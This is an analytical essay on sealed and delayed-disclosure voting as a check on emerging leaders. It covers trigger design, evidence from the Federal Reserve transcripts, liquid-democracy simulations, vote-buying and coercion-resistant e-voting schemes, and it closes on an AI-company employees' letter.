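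People have used related systems with very different results. In 2004, 773 people at Yale entered 5,143 names into a system that revealed one person's interest in another only if it was mutual. The system found 856 matches. Nebraska let opponents in lawsuits deposit settlement offers that would take effect only if the two sides' figures were compatible. They deposited 252 offers, but only one case settled, apparently because the other side usually made no offer. Callisto, a non-profit organisation, later built a matching system for survivors of sexual assault at American universities.

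Sealed votes could also reduce open dissent. A member who would have spoken out, and given others the courage to follow, might instead cast a sealed vote and say nothing. Ayres and Unkovic would let victims complain openly even after using the escrow. The assembly could likewise make clear that members may still speak openly after casting a sealed vote.

### False supporters

Templeton made his votes binding to deter opponents who pose as supporters. Suppose only 45 members want the leader gone, and six of the leader's allies vote yes to bring the count to 51 and expose the 45. Templeton foresaw that such allies might first leave a notarised statement that their support was fake, but under a binding vote they would still have removed the leader they meant to protect.

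Binding votes are a deterrent only while the leader has to obey the result. If the leader can ignore it, the allies risk nothing and the 45 are exposed.

A conditional pledge is easier to sabotage because nothing forces people to carry it out. A company that wanted to know which employees were likely to walk out could ask loyal staff to sign. If every other company had already reached N, the loyal staff could supply the last signatures needed, read the names and go back to work. Requiring a deposit that signatories would lose if they stayed at work would make this more expensive, but it would also deter researchers who already feared losing their income.

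### Infiltrators who probe the count

A leader may want to measure opposition without opening the votes. Suppose the assembly reports only that a vote has failed. If no allies voted yes, the leader knows that there are at most 50 opponents. If ten allies voted yes, there are at most 40. Binding votes make having allies vote yes risky too, because if there were 41 opponents, the ten false votes would remove the leader.

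Repeated votes give a leader a safer way to identify opponents. If the assembly publishes the total each year, the leader can compare the figures before and after one member leaves. If yes votes fall from 45 to 44 and nobody else appears to have changed their mind, the departed member was probably an opponent. The leader can repeat this with members who are transferred or away on long foreign trips. A pledge website that updates its totals continuously is especially exposed, because an employer can see whether the company's total drops on the day someone resigns and withdraws their pledge.

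The assembly can block most of this by voting once, with a fixed list of voters, and publishing no total unless the trigger is met. But its members then lose the encouragement of seeing a count of 45, and they cannot try again after a near miss without giving the leader another chance to probe.

### Plotters who use the same device

Officers planning a coup have much the same problem as the 60 members. An officer who sounds out a colleague may be arrested, so each waits for someone else to begin. A sealed count would let them find out whether enough of them were willing, and the system cannot distinguish a coup from a lawful attempt to remove a tyrant.

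Plotters may even need fewer votes than the 51 the assembly needs, since a dozen officers in the right posts might be enough for a coup. In Kuran's model, the support of a lieutenant stationed in the capital matters more than that of a peasant in a remote region. If advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, as Davidson and colleagues fear, plotters might need so few human partners that they could manage without a sealed count.

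False supporters, however, are a greater danger to plotters than to the assembly. A security service can place its own officers in the group, have them cast the votes needed to reach the threshold, and then read the names. The plotters cannot protect themselves by making the votes legally binding, because no court will enforce a promise to join a coup. They could admit only people they already trust, but they could have asked those people in person without a sealed vote.

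An assembly can make its own system less useful to plotters by accepting only questions it has published in advance and requiring a majority of all its members. But it cannot stop plotters from building a private copy, since the methods are public. A leader who wants to ban sealed counts altogether can therefore point to a real danger, even if the main purpose of the ban is to keep the 60 from finding one another.

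## Opening votes at a fixed date or after a set event

A count-based trigger opens the votes when enough people agree, whether or not anyone has become powerful. The institute's founders want their votes on the eight-year limit to open when the result could restrain somebody. They could instead choose a date, such as the tenth anniversary, or an event, such as one colleague gaining control of both the budget and appointments.

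### How a date can miss the danger

A date is hard to dispute, and it suits timed-release encryption because the key holders only have to look at a calendar.

The founders must choose the date before they know when anyone will gain control. Suppose that one colleague will gain control at some point in the first 20 years, with every moment equally likely. The others can remove the leader for three years after that, until the leader has replaced the people who could have done it. If the votes open at the end of year ten, they may open before anyone has gained control, during the three years when the leader can still be removed, or after those years have passed.

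| When the leader gains control | Chance | Effect of opening the votes in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before the end of year seven | 35% | The result comes too late |
| Between the end of year seven and the end of year ten | 15% | The colleagues can still act on it |
| After year ten | 50% | Everyone learns the result before there is a leader |

Moving the date would not improve the 15 per cent, because any single date from year three to year 20 covers only the three years before it. It would only change whether the opening is more likely to be too early or too late. Opening too early is the milder failure, because the limit then becomes an ordinary public rule that ambitious colleagues know about in advance. But if the votes carry names, someone who rises to power in year 14 will have a list of the founders who wanted to restrain leaders.

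The colleagues could instead vote every three years and open each set of votes when they cast the next. They would always get a result within three years of the leader's rise, from votes cast before the rise. But by the third or fourth vote they may be able to guess who will rise, and would then lose the uncertainty that made the limit easy to support.

### Who declares that the event has happened

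With an event trigger, the founders don't have to guess a date, but they do have to define the event. As with the limit itself, they must choose between narrow and broad wording. The leader can avoid meeting a narrow test, such as "one person approves more than half of all spending", by stopping at 49 per cent, while people can argue about whether anyone meets a broad one, such as "effective control of the institute".

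Someone also has to declare that the event has happened. Suppose the founders appoint five judges to do this. If a colleague comes to dominate, each judge has an 80 per cent chance of declaring it in time. In a year when nobody dominates, each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly declaring that the event has happened, perhaps because a rival of the front-runner has persuaded them. The judges decide independently, and any judge the leader appoints will never declare the event.

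| Judges who must agree, out of five | Chance that they declare a real event in time | The same, after the leader replaces two judges | Chance of a false declaration within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 90% | 57% |
| 3 | 94% | 51% | 8% |
| 4 | 74% | 0% | 0.5% |

Requiring three judges works well until the leader starts filling vacancies. After two replacements, the chance that the votes open is about even, and after three, they stay sealed. Requiring only two judges is much safer against a leader who captures the panel, but the votes will then probably open by mistake.

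In *Open-Secret Voting*, Vermeule (2010) considers a similar problem, which is who should be able to demand a secret ballot in a parliament under outside pressure. A presiding officer from the executive would be a poor choice, because the executive is often the source of the pressure. He considers giving the power to a minority of members, as in Spain's Senate, where 50 senators can require a secret vote at a plenary sitting.

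At the institute, the founders could let any 20 of the 100 colleagues open the votes. To keep the votes sealed, the leader would then need at least 81 people, including himself, rather than three judges, to stay quiet. Coming forward would be dangerous for the 20, but they could submit their demands through a sealed count that opens only when it reaches 20.

The two kinds of trigger can also be combined, so that the votes open when the judges declare the event or at the end of year ten, whichever comes first. A leader who captures the judges can then delay the opening but not prevent it. If he takes over in year four, however, he can still keep the votes sealed for six years, which may be long enough for his purposes.

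### Elections, an emperor's death and the Philadelphia convention

Bowyer proposed keeping legislators' votes secret until the day after the deadline for nominations. This deadline recurs on a timetable and falls some weeks before the election, so voters have time to study the record. By the time party leaders learn who rebelled, they can no longer nominate somebody else, although they can still deny rebels promotion after the election. Bowyer would have preferred elected representatives to propose and debate laws and a jury of conscripted citizens to decide on them. He thought politicians would never agree to that, so he suggested secret voting as a smaller step in the same direction.

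If votes open at the next election, how long each one stays secret depends on when it was cast. In a five-year parliament, a vote in the first month stays secret for almost the whole term, while one cast the day before the election stays secret for a day. A prime minister who can call an early election can also decide when the votes open, and a ruler who cancels elections keeps them sealed indefinitely. Adding a fixed date by which the votes must open, even if no election is held, would prevent them from being sealed indefinitely.

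The Qing emperors of China tied the opening to an event that is harder to postpone, the emperor's own death. The Kangxi Emperor had named his heir openly, and factions formed around his sons and fought over the succession for years. His successor, the Yongzheng Emperor, announced in 1723 that he would choose an heir in secret. He sealed the name in a box behind a plaque in a hall of the Forbidden City and kept a second copy to check it against. Officials opened the box when he died in 1735, and the Qianlong Emperor took the throne.

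Courtiers could not be sure whom to flatter or attack while the heir's name stayed hidden. But the emperor could change the name whenever he liked, and Qianlong chose another son after his first choice died in childhood. Cryptographers would call this arrangement hiding but not binding. The institute needs both properties, because a colleague who could secretly change her vote in year nine might do so to please whoever had gained power by then.

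The delegates who drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 kept their debates secret without setting a date or an event to end the secrecy. James Madison, a leading delegate, believed publicity would have made members reluctant to say what they thought, and he considered the secrecy critical to the convention's success. His notes of the debates appeared in 1840, four years after his death.

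Ferejohn (2010), in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, points out that the Philadelphia convention could only make a proposal, which others had to accept or reject. The constitutional assembly of the French Revolution met in public, where outsiders could intimidate it, but it could make final decisions. Ferejohn finds the case for secrecy much stronger when a body can only make proposals. By that standard, the founders of the institute would need a good reason to seal a vote that binds people who join later.

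He also distinguishes secrecy towards outsiders from secrecy within the group. The Philadelphia delegates hid their debates from the public but heard one another speak. Secrecy only from outsiders would not protect the institute's founders, because the leader they fear will be one of them.

In a footnote, Ferejohn describes Cicero's proposal that Romans vote in secret but be free to show their ballots to leading citizens afterwards to win favour. Ferejohn notes that refusing to show a ballot would itself hint at how someone had voted, and suspects that people would end up voting to please the leading citizens. A dominant colleague could exploit optional opening in the same way, so the trigger should open all the votes or none.

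### The Federal Reserve's five-year delay

The best evidence on how people behave when they expect delayed disclosure comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States and has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at a time. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later extended this to all future ones, with a delay of five years.

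Researchers can therefore compare meetings where members thought their words were private with later ones where they knew the public would read them. The members did not choose the change, and most did not expect it. Greenspan had told Congress that publication, even after five years, would make the meetings bland and sterile.

Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, modelled committee members who want to make the right decision but also care about their reputations. Such members may keep quiet in public for fear of looking uninformed. To test this, Meade and Stasavage recorded how each participant responded to Greenspan's proposals between 1989 and 1997. Greenspan spoke first, the others gave their views, and then the committee voted.

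After 1993, committee members were less likely to disagree aloud with the Federal Reserve chairman, both on interest rates and on the "bias", the committee's signal about future policy. Meade and Stasavage report that the interest-rate result holds after allowing for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. The formal votes did not change, which fits their explanation because those votes had always been public. Their summary gives the direction of the change but not its size.

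In *The FOMC*, Meade found that members dissented in only 7.5 per cent of official votes, but that about 30 per cent disagreed during discussions of short-term interest rates, so the discussions contained plenty of disagreement that could be lost.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, asked whether publicity also made members work harder. They used software to count words and sort them into topics, and analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members present their views of the economy, which they can prepare in advance. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal. The main comparison covers the 19 people who were members when the news broke, from four years before to four years after.

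| Discussion of the economy, per member per meeting | Change after November 1993 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | Up 53% | Strong |
| Words spoken | Up 9.5% | Weak |
| Separate statements | Down 10% | Could be chance |
| Questions asked | Down 2.5% | Could be chance |
| Similarity to the committee's average mix of topics | Up 0.9 to 4.9%, depending on the measure | Strong on two of three measures |

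A typical member went from quoting about seven numbers in this part of a meeting to quoting nearly eleven. In the second part, members also spoke at greater length but made fewer statements and asked fewer questions, a sign that the meetings had become more scripted.

These before-and-after differences could have other causes. The economy changed over the period, and staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with experienced ones. Newer members have more reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more. Changes that affected both groups equally should cancel out in the comparison.

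Relative to their experienced colleagues, newer members used more figures and covered more topics than before when discussing the economy. This suggests that they prepared more thoroughly, which is the "discipline" that supporters of openness hope for. But when responding to Greenspan, they interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less of the language that usually accompanies dissent, showing the conformity that Meade and Stasavage had found.

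Hansen and colleagues weighed discipline against conformity by measuring whether members' choice of topics influenced what other members talked about. They found that newer members became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan, and concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. This shows that others found the newer members' contributions more useful, but not that the committee set better interest rates.

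Some of the disagreement may also have moved to private conversations. Greenspan used to visit the other governors individually before meetings. Hansen and colleagues tested this by looking only at the regional bank presidents, who worked in other cities and had fewer such conversations, and found stronger results.

If votes at the institute carried names, a ten-year delay would probably not stop colleagues from thinking about their future readers. Some would consider the limit more carefully, and others would vote the way they expected a future leader to prefer. The evidence is indirect because the committee delayed publishing its discussions rather than its votes, and its members worried more about their reputations than their jobs. Disclosing only the vote total would give each colleague much less reason to conform.

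Political pressure could also expose a list linking the founders' names to their votes, as it exposed the committee's older transcripts. Members had spoken for years in the belief that nobody would ever read a record of what they said.

### An open vote followed by a secret one

A group can also vote on the same question twice, once openly and once in secret, and compare the results. Bentham recommended this for assemblies that seem to be under a hidden influence. His example was a Polish council that he believed Russia had bribed or intimidated. The council rejected a plan to raise an army under independent leadership by 148 votes to 114 in an open vote, then approved it by 140 to 122 in a secret one.

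One of Vermeule's modern examples is the Italian parliament, which in the 1970s and 1980s voted first openly and then secretly on bills that the government had made a matter of confidence. In 1986, Bettino Craxi's government won the open vote by more than 100 but lost the secret one. Craxi had to resign, though he was leading a new government within weeks.

In 1964, the congress of the Universal Postal Union voted openly to exclude South Africa over apartheid, by 58 votes to 30 with 26 abstentions. In the secret vote, 56 were in favour, 58 were against and 3 abstained. Support for exclusion hardly changed, so most of those who abstained in public seem to have opposed it in private.

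Bentham thought the secret vote revealed what an assembly really wanted. Vermeule disagrees, because a difference between the secret and public votes does not show which one is sincere or better considered. John Stuart Mill, for example, thought voting in public made people set aside selfish motives they could not defend. On that view, the delegates who opposed sanctions against South Africa only in secret were voting less responsibly rather than more honestly.

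Secrecy can also protect favouritism. After a scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, figure-skating authorities made judges' marks anonymous to reduce bias. Skaters' advantage from having a judge of their own nationality then grew, probably because the public could no longer watch for corrupt judging.

Vermeule also finds a contradiction in Bentham's argument. If the secret vote is the true one, the open vote adds nothing. Worse, members who know that the secret vote will override the open one may posture in the open vote.

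He gives a better reason for holding both an open and a secret vote, which is that each can be checked against the other. Open voting encourages people to choose something they can defend, while secret voting frees them from pressure. Outsiders can have more confidence in the result if the two votes agree, and any difference between them is informative. If the open vote comes first, members can also learn from how people they respect voted, but they may just copy them. Holding both votes at the same time prevents this copying.

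This works best when the members share a goal, disagree about the facts and are only giving advice. A panel of scientists can hand both results to a government agency and let it decide. If the vote is binding, the group needs a rule for what happens when the results conflict. The method works less well when members want different things, as legislators often do.

The institute could use the method as a warning system. Suppose that in year five the colleagues vote twice on whether to keep their director, once openly and once under seal. Both votes are advisory. The open vote is 92 to 8 in favour, but when the sealed votes are opened in year ten, the count is 55 to 45 against. The director can reasonably reply that some of the 55 were settling private grudges, but can no longer cite the 92 as proof of willing support. The result may come five years too late to help the colleagues, so a shorter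 seal would be better here.

### Hiding delegations until the count

In the examples so far, the seal protects voters from someone who has already gained power. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* proposes using a seal to prevent power from building up. Liquid democracy lets people vote directly or delegate their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on. Most existing systems show delegations as people make them, so a delegate who gains an early lead looks like a safe choice and attracts more votes.

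In the proposed system, each voter encrypts a ranked list of delegates together with a fallback ballot, which counts only if all those delegates fail to vote. All the encrypted messages are the same length, so observers cannot tell whether a voter has delegated. They can see which pseudonymous account posted a message, when, and how often. The messages stay secret until the count, when the system decrypts them all, with the pseudonyms still attached, so that anyone can check the result.

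Nobody has yet run such a system on a large scale, so Li and Pournaras, who designed it, simulated its effects. They used data on 222 people who had voted on a local budget in the Swiss town of Aarau. The less expert half delegated their votes to the most expert tenth, favouring people similar to them in age, district and politics. When delegations were visible, a delegate who already had c delegations became more attractive by a factor of

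(1 + c)ʰ,

where h is the strength of herding. If h is 1.5, a delegate with nine delegations is about 32 times as likely to attract the next voter as an equally suitable delegate with none. If h is 0.3, the factor is only 2.

| Result | Sealed | Visible, with strong herding (h = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest delegate's share of first-choice delegations | 14% | 64% |
| Inequality of voting power among delegates | 0.34 | 0.73 |
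| Inequality of voting power among all voters | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The last two rows use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equal power and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. Sealing makes a large difference among the delegates but a small one across the whole electorate, partly because half of the voters still cast their own votes. In a separate model, where delegates could pass votes on, one person ended up with almost all the voting power when delegations were visible, while the largest share was about 24 per cent when they were sealed.

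The simulation sets h to zero whenever delegations are sealed, so these results show how much concentration herding could cause, but not how much of that herding a seal would prevent. Nobody has measured h for delegated votes, and the range Li and Pournaras use comes from other online networks. Some herding could continue under a seal because people would still talk. A popular colleague could claim to have 40 delegations, although she could not prove it before the count.

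When the most popular 30 per cent of delegates failed to vote in the simulation, ranked lists and fallback ballots reduced the share of lost votes from 26 to 3 per cent on data from 20 other local budget votes. Sealing contributed little to that improvement, but it did help when voters could name only one delegate and had no fallback. In the Aarau data, 30 per cent of votes were then lost to the same kind of failure with sealed delegations, compared with 51 per cent with visible ones under strong herding.

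If the 100 colleagues delegated their votes on everyday decisions, sealing could make it harder for one of them to turn early popularity into control. The benefit would be greatest in the first vote, because once the delegations are opened, everyone can see which accounts attracted the most votes before the next round begins. Keeping the delegations sealed for longer would avoid this, but nobody could check the count until they were opened.

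## Honest voting, reprisals and vote-buying

Whatever trigger the institute's founders choose, they also have to decide whether to disclose how each person voted or only the total. Disclosing names could show that the dominant colleague once supported the limit. But people who expect others to see how they voted may not vote honestly.

### Four cases

| What the founders open | A colleague who later gains power | A colleague who never does |
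|---|---|---|
| Names and votes | Has a reason to vote yes as cover, whatever she intends | Risks punishment for voting yes |
| Only the total | Can vote no and later claim to have voted yes | Can vote yes safely, but cannot show how the leader voted |

Revealing how each person voted can easily distort the vote, because one vote rarely decides the result. On the earlier figures, a colleague with a 10 per cent chance of becoming dominant is 3.5 units better off without the limit. But her vote changes the result only if exactly 50 of the other 99 vote yes. Even if each of them is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance is about 8 per cent, so a no vote is worth only about 0.28 units to her. If a recorded yes will be worth more than that to her in year ten, she votes yes. It may well be worth more, since people are slower to unite against someone who seems to have accepted limits from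 the start.

A colleague with a 1 per cent chance of dominating is 4.15 units better off with the limit, so her yes vote is worth at most about 0.33 units to her. If losing her job would leave her 5 units worse off, she will vote no when she sees more than about a 7 per cent chance that a future leader will dismiss everyone who voted yes. The ambitious may therefore vote yes and the cautious no, and the opened list would then be nearly the reverse of what people wanted.

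If a leader who intends to stay in power votes for a limit on the record, colleagues can quote that vote. A leader who expects to be strong enough to ignore colleagues' objections may prefer to vote no and say later that they never agreed to the limit.

In *Unveiling the Vote*, Brennan and Pettit defend open voting. They reject the assumption that people who vote in private reliably vote for the outcome they want. They also distinguish the "preference ideal", under which people vote for what they want overall, which is mostly what suits them, from the "judgement ideal", under which people vote for what they think is best for everyone. They argue that secrecy is unlikely to achieve either ideal and, like Mill, expect open voting to favour the judgement ideal. On this view, there is nothing wrong with an ambitious colleague voting for the limit only because others will see her vote.

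Brennan and Pettit accept that bribery, intimidation and blackmail weaken their case, but they think many modern societies can prevent them without secret voting. The institute cannot rely on that, because its founders expect one person to control everybody's salary. Far milder pressures changed how the Berkeley students voted and how openly the Federal Reserve's committee disagreed.

### What a total reveals about the leader

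A unanimous total would expose everyone, including the leader. If 95 colleagues voted yes and all 100 were equally likely to rise, the leader supported the limit with a probability of 95 per cent. But if each opponent was ten times as likely to rise as each supporter, the five opponents count as 50 people, and the probability falls to 95/(95 + 50), or about 66 per cent. More generally, if y colleagues voted yes and each opponent was k times as likely to rise, the probability is

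y / (y + k(100 − y)).

| Yes votes | Opponents equally likely to rise | Ten times as likely | Fifty times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99% | 91% | 66% |
| 95 | 95% | 66% | 28% |
| 90 | 90% | 47% | 15% |
| 60 | 60% | 13% | 3% |

Large values of k are plausible. On the earlier figures, only colleagues with more than a 5.9 per cent chance of dominating have a selfish reason to vote no. If five colleagues each have a 10 per cent chance, they vote no, and the other 95 share the remaining 50 per cent. A vote of 95 to 5 then gives no indication of how the leader voted, because the leader is as likely to have opposed the limit as to have supported it.

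The other 99 could find out more by telling one another how they voted. If there are 95 yes votes and 94 came from them, the leader must have cast the other one. But they would need proof of one another's votes, since a single false claim would make the result wrong.

Totals reveal more when some votes count for more than others. If the chair of the finance committee had 1.5 votes and everyone else had one, a yes total of 95.5 would show that the chair voted yes. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, studied this problem in online organisations whose members vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. They took 3,844 proposals from 31 organisations with public voting records, hid the individual votes, and tried to reconstruct them from the totals. They ruled out an option for any voter whose weight exceeded that option's total, and they searched for the one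 combination of voters whose weights added up to the published figure. They recovered a significant fraction of the votes.

The proposed remedy is to add a small random amount to each published total and correct the announced winner if the noise would change it. The institute could do the same. A true total of 100 might then appear as 97, which would no longer reveal how everyone voted. The leader could then dispute the exact figure, but not the result.

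Publishing a total can also change how people vote. Kellogg Insight describes a model by Ronen Gradwohl that compares three procedures. Open voting shows each person's vote, anonymous voting shows only the tally, and secret voting shows only which side won. The model has two voters and an outside observer. A tally of 2 to 0 exposes both voters, while 1 to 1 leaves the observer unsure who voted which way. Under anonymous voting, voters who value privacy sometimes vote for the option they think is worse, to make the tally less revealing. They have little reason to do this in an open vote, where it would hide nothing, or in a secret one, where nobody sees the tally.

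Gradwohl concludes that anonymous voting is the least likely of the three to produce the right outcome, although it can leave voters happier than secret voting. He says this applies mainly to small groups, because a large tally reveals almost nothing about any one person. At the institute, it would matter most if the vote were nearly unanimous. A supporter who expected a result of 100 to 0 might vote no so that nobody could be sure how any other individual voted. The founders could remove that motive by announcing only whether the limit passed, but a leader could then claim that it had passed by a single vote.

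### Cheap talk and costly votes

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it costs nothing, whether or not it is true. Suppose that half the colleagues sincerely accept the limit and all of them vote yes. The other half intend to ignore it, but each of them votes yes with probability q. The chance that a yes voter is sincere is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q).

If all insincere people vote yes, q is 1 and the chance that a yes voter is sincere is 50 per cent, the same as before anyone voted. If only a fifth of them vote yes, the chance is 83 per cent. A yes vote is therefore informative only if something discourages insincere people from casting it.

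Making the result binding is not enough to deter an ambitious colleague from voting yes insincerely, because her no vote was worth only about 0.28 units even in a close contest. A bond would be a stronger deterrent. A yes vote would commit the voter to forfeit a sum, B, if she becomes dominant and stays beyond eight years. A voter who plans to leave on time expects to lose nothing, while one who plans to stay and has a 10 per cent chance of dominating expects to lose 0.1B. If a recorded yes is worth 1 unit to her as cover, any bond above 10 units makes her expected loss greater than that benefit.

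A bond of this size would reveal something about people's intentions on the founding day, but it would not make a leader step down. Staying is worth 80 units on the earlier figures, so a leader who had changed their mind would give up the 10-unit bond and stay. The bond would also fail if the institute opened only the total, because nobody could tell whether the leader had voted yes and owed the money.

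### Why a buyer needs proof

A vote that has little effect on the result is also cheap to buy. Suppose one favourite has a 50 per cent chance of dominating and the other 99 colleagues share the remaining chance equally. The favourite is 37.5 units better off without the limit. If 90 colleagues intend to vote for the limit, the favourite has to get 40 of them to switch to defeat it.

Each supporter gains about 4.6 units if the limit passes. Even with an 8 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote, she gives up only about 0.36 units by selling it. If sellers can prove how they voted, 40 votes cost about 15 units, and the favourite makes a large profit. If sellers cannot prove it, the favourite can only offer bribes that are paid if the limit fails. A supporter's vote then has the same small chance of deciding whether she is paid as of deciding whether the limit passes, so she will want at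 least 4.6 units to change it. Forty such bribes cost about 183 units, far more than the favourite stands to gain.

Breckenridge and colleagues measure privacy by the size of the smallest successful bribe. That bribe is smallest when the organisers publish every vote and largest when they publish only the winner. Publishing totals falls in between, because a buyer can make payment depend on them, for example by paying only if one side wins by more than ten percentage points. They also report that vote-buying in one cryptocurrency system, Curve, is already a market worth more than $250 million, and that a service called LobbyFi controls 8 to 14 per cent of the votes on major proposals in another.

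Coercion needs the same proof, with a threat in place of a payment. Encryption alone does not prevent it, as Yin, Zhang and colleagues point out in *A Scalable Coercion-resistant Blockchain Decision-making Scheme*, because the random number that hides a vote can also prove what it was. A small example from Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, an introduction to electronic voting, shows how. The voter encrypts a vote m with a random number r by publishing the remainders of

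5ʳ and 5ᵐ × 8ʳ

after dividing by 23. Let 2 stand for yes and 1 for no. A colleague who votes yes with r = 3 publishes 10 and 12. If she tells a buyer that r was 3, the buyer can repeat the sum. A no vote would have produced 10 and 7, so she must have voted yes.

She could destroy r as soon as she has voted. IPTF's *resilient civic participation*, a proposal for anonymous petitions, has signers' devices similarly overwrite the secret values behind each signature once the dispute period has passed. Someone who seizes a device a year later cannot use it to reconstruct what its owner signed. IPTF observes that whenever a list of signers has become evidence against them, the list was unchanged, even if the regime was different. Destroying r would protect the institute's colleagues from a leader who emerges in year six, but not from a buyer who demands r on the founding day.

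### Defences against coercion

The traditional defence is a private booth and identical ballot papers, which the Australian colonies introduced in 1856. Until then, according to Keeler and Smyth, each party could print its own ballots, and observers could tell how people voted from the paper's size and style.

Remote voting lacks the privacy of a voting booth. A "receipt-free" system prevents voters from proving afterwards how they voted. Coercion resistance is a stronger requirement because it must also protect voters from someone who instructs them before or during the vote. Yin and colleagues sort the main methods into three groups.

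| Method | How the voter escapes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | A device chooses the random number and never reveals it, so she can lie about her vote | Everyone needs a device and has to trust it |
| Fake credentials | She votes with a false credential while the coercer watches, and the count ignores that ballot | She has to hide the real credential and trust whoever issued it |
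| Re-voting | She votes again after the coercer leaves, and only the last ballot counts | The coercer may stay until voting ends |

The best-known system with fake credentials, called JCJ, works as follows:

1. The election authority gives each voter a secret credential over a private channel and publishes an encrypted copy.
2. It also gives her a proof that the credential is genuine. She could have made up this proof herself, so it convinces her but would not convince anyone else.
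3. She attaches her encrypted credential to her encrypted vote.
4. If someone coerces her, she invents a credential, makes up a matching proof, and votes as instructed. She casts her real vote at another time.
5. Officials shuffle all the ballots, compare the encrypted credentials with the published list, and discard ballots with false ones before decrypting the rest.

The number of comparisons in the last step grows quickly with the number of voters. Yin and colleagues avoid this by letting voters publish false credentials that carry no voting power. This matters for elections with 10,000 voters, but the institute has only 100 voters.

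A coercer who waits until the last minute is harder to defeat. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026), a paper on vulnerabilities in the recent voting protocol *Loki*, argues that voters need secrets arranged in advance to resist such coercion. The institute's founders could arrange these secrets before anyone is powerful enough to interfere, but doing so for a second vote in year six would be much harder.

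### When the election authority is the coercer

Most of these methods rely on honest officials at some point. A leader who controlled the institute's elections could hold every decryption key and read every vote. In *Anamorphic Voting*, Giustolisi, Rakeei and Lenzini (2025) ask whether voters could still tell an outside auditor what they really want, an ability they call "ballot freedom". They assume that the authority runs the voting software as specified, but sees all the data and controls every channel voters can use to communicate.

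Their method hides a message in the random numbers. One version suits systems such as Estonia's, which let people vote more than once:

1. The auditor picks a private number, a, and publishes gᵃ, where g is public, as in Li and colleagues' system.
2. The voter casts the vote that the authority demands, using a random number r. The encrypted ballot includes gʳ.
3. She hashes gᵃʳ × gᵈ, where d is her true vote, and uses the result, s, as the random number in a second ballot with the same demanded vote. That ballot includes gˢ.
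4. The auditor raises gʳ to the power a to get gᵃʳ, tries each possible d, and finds the one that reproduces gˢ.

The authority decrypts both ballots and sees only votes that follow its orders. It cannot repeat the auditor's check, because it knows neither a nor r. Other versions hide the message in a single ballot and its digital signature, or in the ballot and its attached proof.

The hidden vote does not change the official count, but it could show how poorly that count reflects voters' views. If the leader announced a unanimous vote of confidence, an auditor abroad might report that 60 of the 100 had secretly voted no. Giustolisi and colleagues note that some voting apps may not let voters choose the random number, so those voters would need modified software. The researchers leave a formal treatment of the idea for later work. The auditor is also a new point of failure, since a leader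 who obtained *a* could read every hidden vote in the old records.

*Anamorphic E-Voting* (Michalas 2026) applies related encryption to vote-buying, letting a voter cast her real vote together with a hidden fake one. Both schemes work only if the voter has something to hide from the authority and someone else to receive it.

### Deniability protects the leader too

Coercion resistance requires that a voter can never prove how she voted. A sealed vote that opens with names gives everyone that proof, at a time or under a condition known in advance. A buyer could pay half the bribe on the founding day and half when the names appear. An ambitious colleague could warn the others that he will read the list in year ten. The delay weakens both the bribe and the threat, since the buyer may not pay the rest and the colleague may never gain power, but revealing names still conflicts with coercion resistance.

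A compromise that opens only the leader's vote could still expose everyone else's. Nobody knows on the founding day who the leader will be, so the system must be able to open anyone's vote. The key holders can therefore open every vote, and the leader may force them to.

The defences against coercion would also give the leader an excuse. If the opened ballot is a yes vote, the leader can claim to have cast it with a fake credential while somebody was watching. The institute could refute this only by proving which credential was real, and if it could do that for the leader, it could do it for every other voter.

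The founders could separate the two tasks by holding an anonymous vote on the limit and requiring anyone who later becomes director to accept it publicly before taking office. That would put the leader's promise on record without exposing the other 99. The promise would still be empty unless breaking it had consequences, and the requirement would not cover a leader who ruled without the title.

### Doubts about secrecy

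These designs help only if voters trust them, and many people doubt even ordinary secret ballots. In a nationally representative American survey reported in *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (2012), 25 per cent of respondents did not believe their choices were kept secret. Social pressures also appeared to influence the votes of these doubters more than those of other respondents. This is a correlation, so the doubters may have differed from other voters in other ways. More than 70 per cent of respondents told others how they had voted, which suggests many people see little danger in others knowing their vote when the stakes are ordinary.

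*The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy* (Dowling, Doherty and colleagues, 2019) found that many Americans thought that someone could match their ballot to their name, or that someone had been able to see their choices as they voted.

An experiment gives better evidence that beliefs about ballot secrecy affect behaviour. Before the 2010 general election, Gerber, Huber and colleagues sent registered voters letters explaining how the law and officials protect ballot secrecy. *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* reports that the letters raised turnout among people with no record of voting but had no apparent effect on people who had voted before. The experiment did not measure whether the letters made people vote more honestly.

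If 90 of the institute's colleagues wanted the limit, but a quarter of them doubted the seal and half of those doubters voted no, about 79 would vote for it. The limit would still pass, but the leader would be more likely to have opposed it. Voters may also trust a ten-year seal less than a polling booth, because they cannot see for themselves that the seal will hold.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

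In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Signatories could withhold their names, but their employers were still shown. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on launch day, lists 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The largest groups came from Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62).

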